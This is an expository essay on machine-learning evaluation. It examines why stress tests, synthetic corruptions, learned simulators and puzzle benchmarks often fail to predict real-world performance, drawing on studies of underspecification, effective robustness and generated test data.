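A suite can rank models fairly well and still get the size of the differences wrong. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot control programs, called policies, in a standard simulator and then in video models that predict what the robot's camera would show. One video model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator, but it underestimated the three best policies. Their success rates in the simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%, while the video model's estimates were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. A developer relying on these estimates would have ranked the best policy last of the three. No real robot was tested,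 so the comparison shows only how well one simulator predicts another.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) calls for such simulators to preserve the ranking, success rates and risks of real use, but its main measure is a correlation, which can be perfect even if every estimate is 20 points too high.

### Equal scores, different weaknesses

It isn't always clear whether a weakness found by a stress test is specific to the model tested or shared by other models trained the same way. Training is underspecified if it can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this can happen even when the form of the model is exactly right.

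Their example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%.

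D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same starting point. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The pixelation, contrast and brightness tests come from ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. ObjectNet contains real photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

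| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.3) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed widely on pixelated ones. If a researcher compared two designs using one run of each, seeds alone could easily produce a 3-point gap. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and neither did its accuracy under a different corruption.

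In this experiment, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ far less on ObjectNet's real photographs than on the artificial corruptions. All of them do badly on ObjectNet, so most of that failure has a cause they share.

The second experiment used the language model BERT. Using different random seeds, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link professions with "he" or "she" and the share of women in those jobs. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study of different types of models had found 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered nearly as much as changing the type of model. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, and that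 claims about an architecture require testing models trained with several seeds.

Newer work still finds that the random seed affects generalisation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed, then fine-tuned each on the same task. Among runs with final pretraining losses within 5% of each other, accuracy on cases unlike the fine-tuning data varied 7.2-fold. Only 15 of the 278 models generalised well. Two of these were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected in a random sample of 27.

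Other studies find more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But the second study compared next-token predictions, which training directly rewards, and models can agree on those and still differ on a stress test.

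### Doing better than ordinary accuracy predicts

A model may do well on a stress test simply because it is more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, consider two models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on a harder one, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B still scores higher on the harder test, although its accuracy drops far more.

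Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve, β, to models trained without any special attention to robustness. It gives the usual accuracy on the harder test for each level of ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the harder test, and models with 90% usually get 79%. Then A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −3.

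The study covers 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions. Some conditions are synthetic, such as added noise or simulated fog. Others are natural shifts, which use unmodified images, as in ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. No single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts.

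These correlations are low partly because ordinary accuracy left so little variation to predict. It explained almost all the differences between standard models on ImageNetV2, and even the best of the accurate models scored only 2.1 points above that trend. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful either. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the curve. But that training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than a ResNet-50 that hadn't been trained this way.

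In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion with new sets of real images. One set contained 1,000 blurry photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Another contained 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on distorted images cut ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary images of the same objects stayed at about 8%, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

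The same methods did little for photographs of shop fronts. A network trained on shops in North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. The best of four kinds of training on distorted images lowered the French error rate to 55.4%, and the other three raised it. Such training helps when the real change also affects texture or sharpness, but not when the buildings themselves look different. The two studies are therefore compatible, although Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in calling ImageNet-C a general proxy for real-world robustness.

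*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison for models that label every pixel of a street scene. The table shows the correlation between models' scores under artificial and real conditions.

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
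| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for models' ordinary accuracy, so their results do not establish their conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather to compare models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for ordinary accuracy when it compares language models' scores on different shifted tests. The same calculation would show how much artificial weather improves predictions beyond what ordinary accuracy already provides.

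### Newer vision and language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with 42 corruptions, each at three strengths, and seven other changes. Models with more parameters were not consistently more robust. It is mostly unknown whether these scores predict robustness to natural shifts because, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), researchers have done little work on natural variation in tasks other than image classification.

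For language models, the best evidence comes from work on long texts. *HELMET* (2024) compared how 35 models ranked on simple synthetic tests and on realistic tasks. None of the synthetic tests had an average rank correlation with the realistic tasks above 0.8. For typical distributions of scores, a correlation of 0.8 means that roughly one pair of models in five is ranked in the opposite order. Most models scored either almost perfectly or almost zero on the basic needle test, so it could not separate models within either group. Tests with more distracting text separated them better.

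The same problem appears in *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding positions. All the methods scored almost perfectly on two synthetic recall tests with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but their results differed clearly on realistic tasks.

### Generators learned from real data

Some researchers try to make a suite more realistic by learning the generator from real data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) does this for tables of personal or medical records. A test set may contain too few people from a small group to give a reliable score, and none from a hospital that has yet to use the model. The method, 3S Testing, has three steps:

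1. Train a generative model on the real test set.
2. Use it to produce more records for the small group or for a changed population.
3. Score the model under test on the new records.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models on American prostate cancer patients and estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. They knew how a few features, such as age, were distributed in Britain, and generated the other features. In another experiment, they trained models on Covid-19 patients from the south of Brazil and estimated their accuracy on patients from the north. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

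| Basis of the estimate | US to UK | South to north Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Original test data | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Original test data, resampled to fit the new population | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Best of three specialised methods | 20.1 | 16.3 |

In the British case, 3S Testing did well on size and also ranked the models correctly. But the averages hide a large error in the Brazilian experiment, where its estimate for a neural network was off by 17.8 points. One of the specialised methods was off by only 3.3.

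The method assumes that the generated features depend on the known ones in the same way in both places. This assumption failed when the researchers knew only one British feature. A hospital without its own outcome data could not check whether the assumption holds.

The results for small groups are less clear. For combinations of two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error was 11.9 points with 3S Testing and 20.3 points with real test data. A shortage of data does not explain the 20.3-point error, because the researchers left out combinations with fewer than 100 records, and with 100 records the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points.

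The choice of generator also matters a lot. Van Breugel and colleagues compared three types of generator on groups defined by race. The table shows the error for each group in percentage points.

| Group's share of the data | CTGAN | Normalising flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

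All three generators used the same training settings, which may have suited CTGAN best. But even CTGAN's data gave an accuracy estimate that was off by 17.6 points for the second-largest group, and this error barely changed between runs. About 190 of the 2,100 test records that the paper describes would belong to that group. That is enough to measure accuracy with a standard error below 4 points, so the real data should have given a better estimate.

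Van Breugel and colleagues suggest training several generators and using the spread of their estimates as a warning. For groups with fewer than ten records, the resulting intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, so a user would be right to collect more data. But because the generators all learn from the same records, they can share errors that the spread won't reveal.

A learned generator also lacks much of what makes synthetic tests useful. It predicts the correct label instead of deriving it from a rule, as a handwritten generator does, so the test may mark a correct answer wrong. Researchers no longer know the best possible score, and if they change one property of the data, they can't be sure what else has changed.

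Learned robot simulators show how such false labels arise. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline video models often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The fitted relationship was

estimated success rate = 0.919 × actual success rate + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The model that *DreamTrue* introduces reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against another simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the comparison with real robots, though with only three policies and five real runs of each policy per task. Both of the learned simulators it tested made the tasks look easier than they were.

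Learned simulators seem better at ranking policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-robot leaderboard's ranking of eight policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such agreement depends on the policies tested, because a new policy might exploit an error in the simulator. But handwritten simulators often miss real conditions, so their results correlate poorly with real outcomes, as Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) point out in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*.

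### Why results fail to carry over

The simplest reason is that the suite leaves out whatever causes the failure in use. Adding blur or noise to images doesn't test whether a model can recognise a French pharmacy. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises general-purpose corruptions for overlooking problems specific to one field of use. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds that corruptions mainly test perception. A model may read a noisy image correctly and still fail when an image contains a meaningful but irrelevant object. A suite can also contain a regularity that is weaker in real data, as with varsortability.

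Difficulties can also interact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) took short problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and inserted distracting text between the evidence and the question. Five language models did substantially worse on the longer versions, even when they could repeat all the evidence word for word. A suite that tested retrieval only on long texts and reasoning only on short ones would have missed this failure.

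To predict the size of a loss, researchers also need to know how common each difficulty is. If the conditions don't overlap, the average loss in use is

loss = Σ (share of cases in a condition) × (loss in that condition)

Suppose camera system A loses 20 points of accuracy in fog and 2 at night, while B loses 5 in fog and 10 at night. A suite that weights the two conditions equally gives an average loss of 11 points for A and 7.5 for B. But if fog makes up 2% of real driving and night 30%, A loses 1.0 point overall and B loses 3.1. The suite's average therefore favors the wrong system, even though each loss was measured correctly. Using natural examples doesn't remove this problem. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* builds stress tests from such examples and finds that design choices can still change the conclusions.

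### Models trained on the test family

A stress test also stops measuring how a model handles unfamiliar inputs if similar examples appear in its training data. ImageNet-C was a distribution shift for models trained on ImageNet alone. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most of its corruptions are no longer a shift for models trained on web images, which already include blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A high score may therefore reflect exposure to those corruptions during training rather than a general ability to handle new ones. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) likewise finds that vision-language models cope fairly well with many common corruptions, and suggests that their training data may be the reason. *LAION-C* introduces six new kinds of distortion that were still difficult for GPT-4o and the Gemini models of the time, but these too will stop being useful once similar images enter the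 training data.

Models are often trained on puzzles deliberately, because a generator can produce unlimited problems and check the answers automatically, which is convenient for reinforcement learning. A higher puzzle score is then evidence of better performance on other tasks only to the extent that the training transfers.

Training on one puzzle sometimes hardly helps even with similar puzzles. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained vision-language models on jigsaws, on fitting missing patches into images or on judging rotations. Training on one puzzle improved the score on that puzzle but not on the others, which could fall below the original model's scores. Training on a mixture of the three improved all three scores. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%.

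Other studies find broader benefits. With *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of problem generators, training on algorithmic tasks improved performance on algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. The algebra and geometry problems came from the same library, so familiarity with its question style may explain some of the gain. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) avoids this problem by testing on separate mathematics benchmarks. Its 7-billion-parameter model was post-trained only on puzzles, with no mathematics problems, and still improved on hard mathematics. The model was probably trained on plenty of mathematics earlier, so the puzzles may have taught it to use that knowledge better.

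The benefit also depends on the target task. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training helped with mathematics but not with programming. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding generated logic problems to mathematics training raised scores on competition-style mathematics tests by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average. These gains are useful but small compared with the difference between 30% and 97% on the logic test. After training on a puzzle family, a model's score on those puzzles can rise sharply while its performance elsewhere improves little or not at all. To measure the improvement elsewhere, researchers would have to test the model before and after the training, both on puzzles from an unrelated generator and on the real task.
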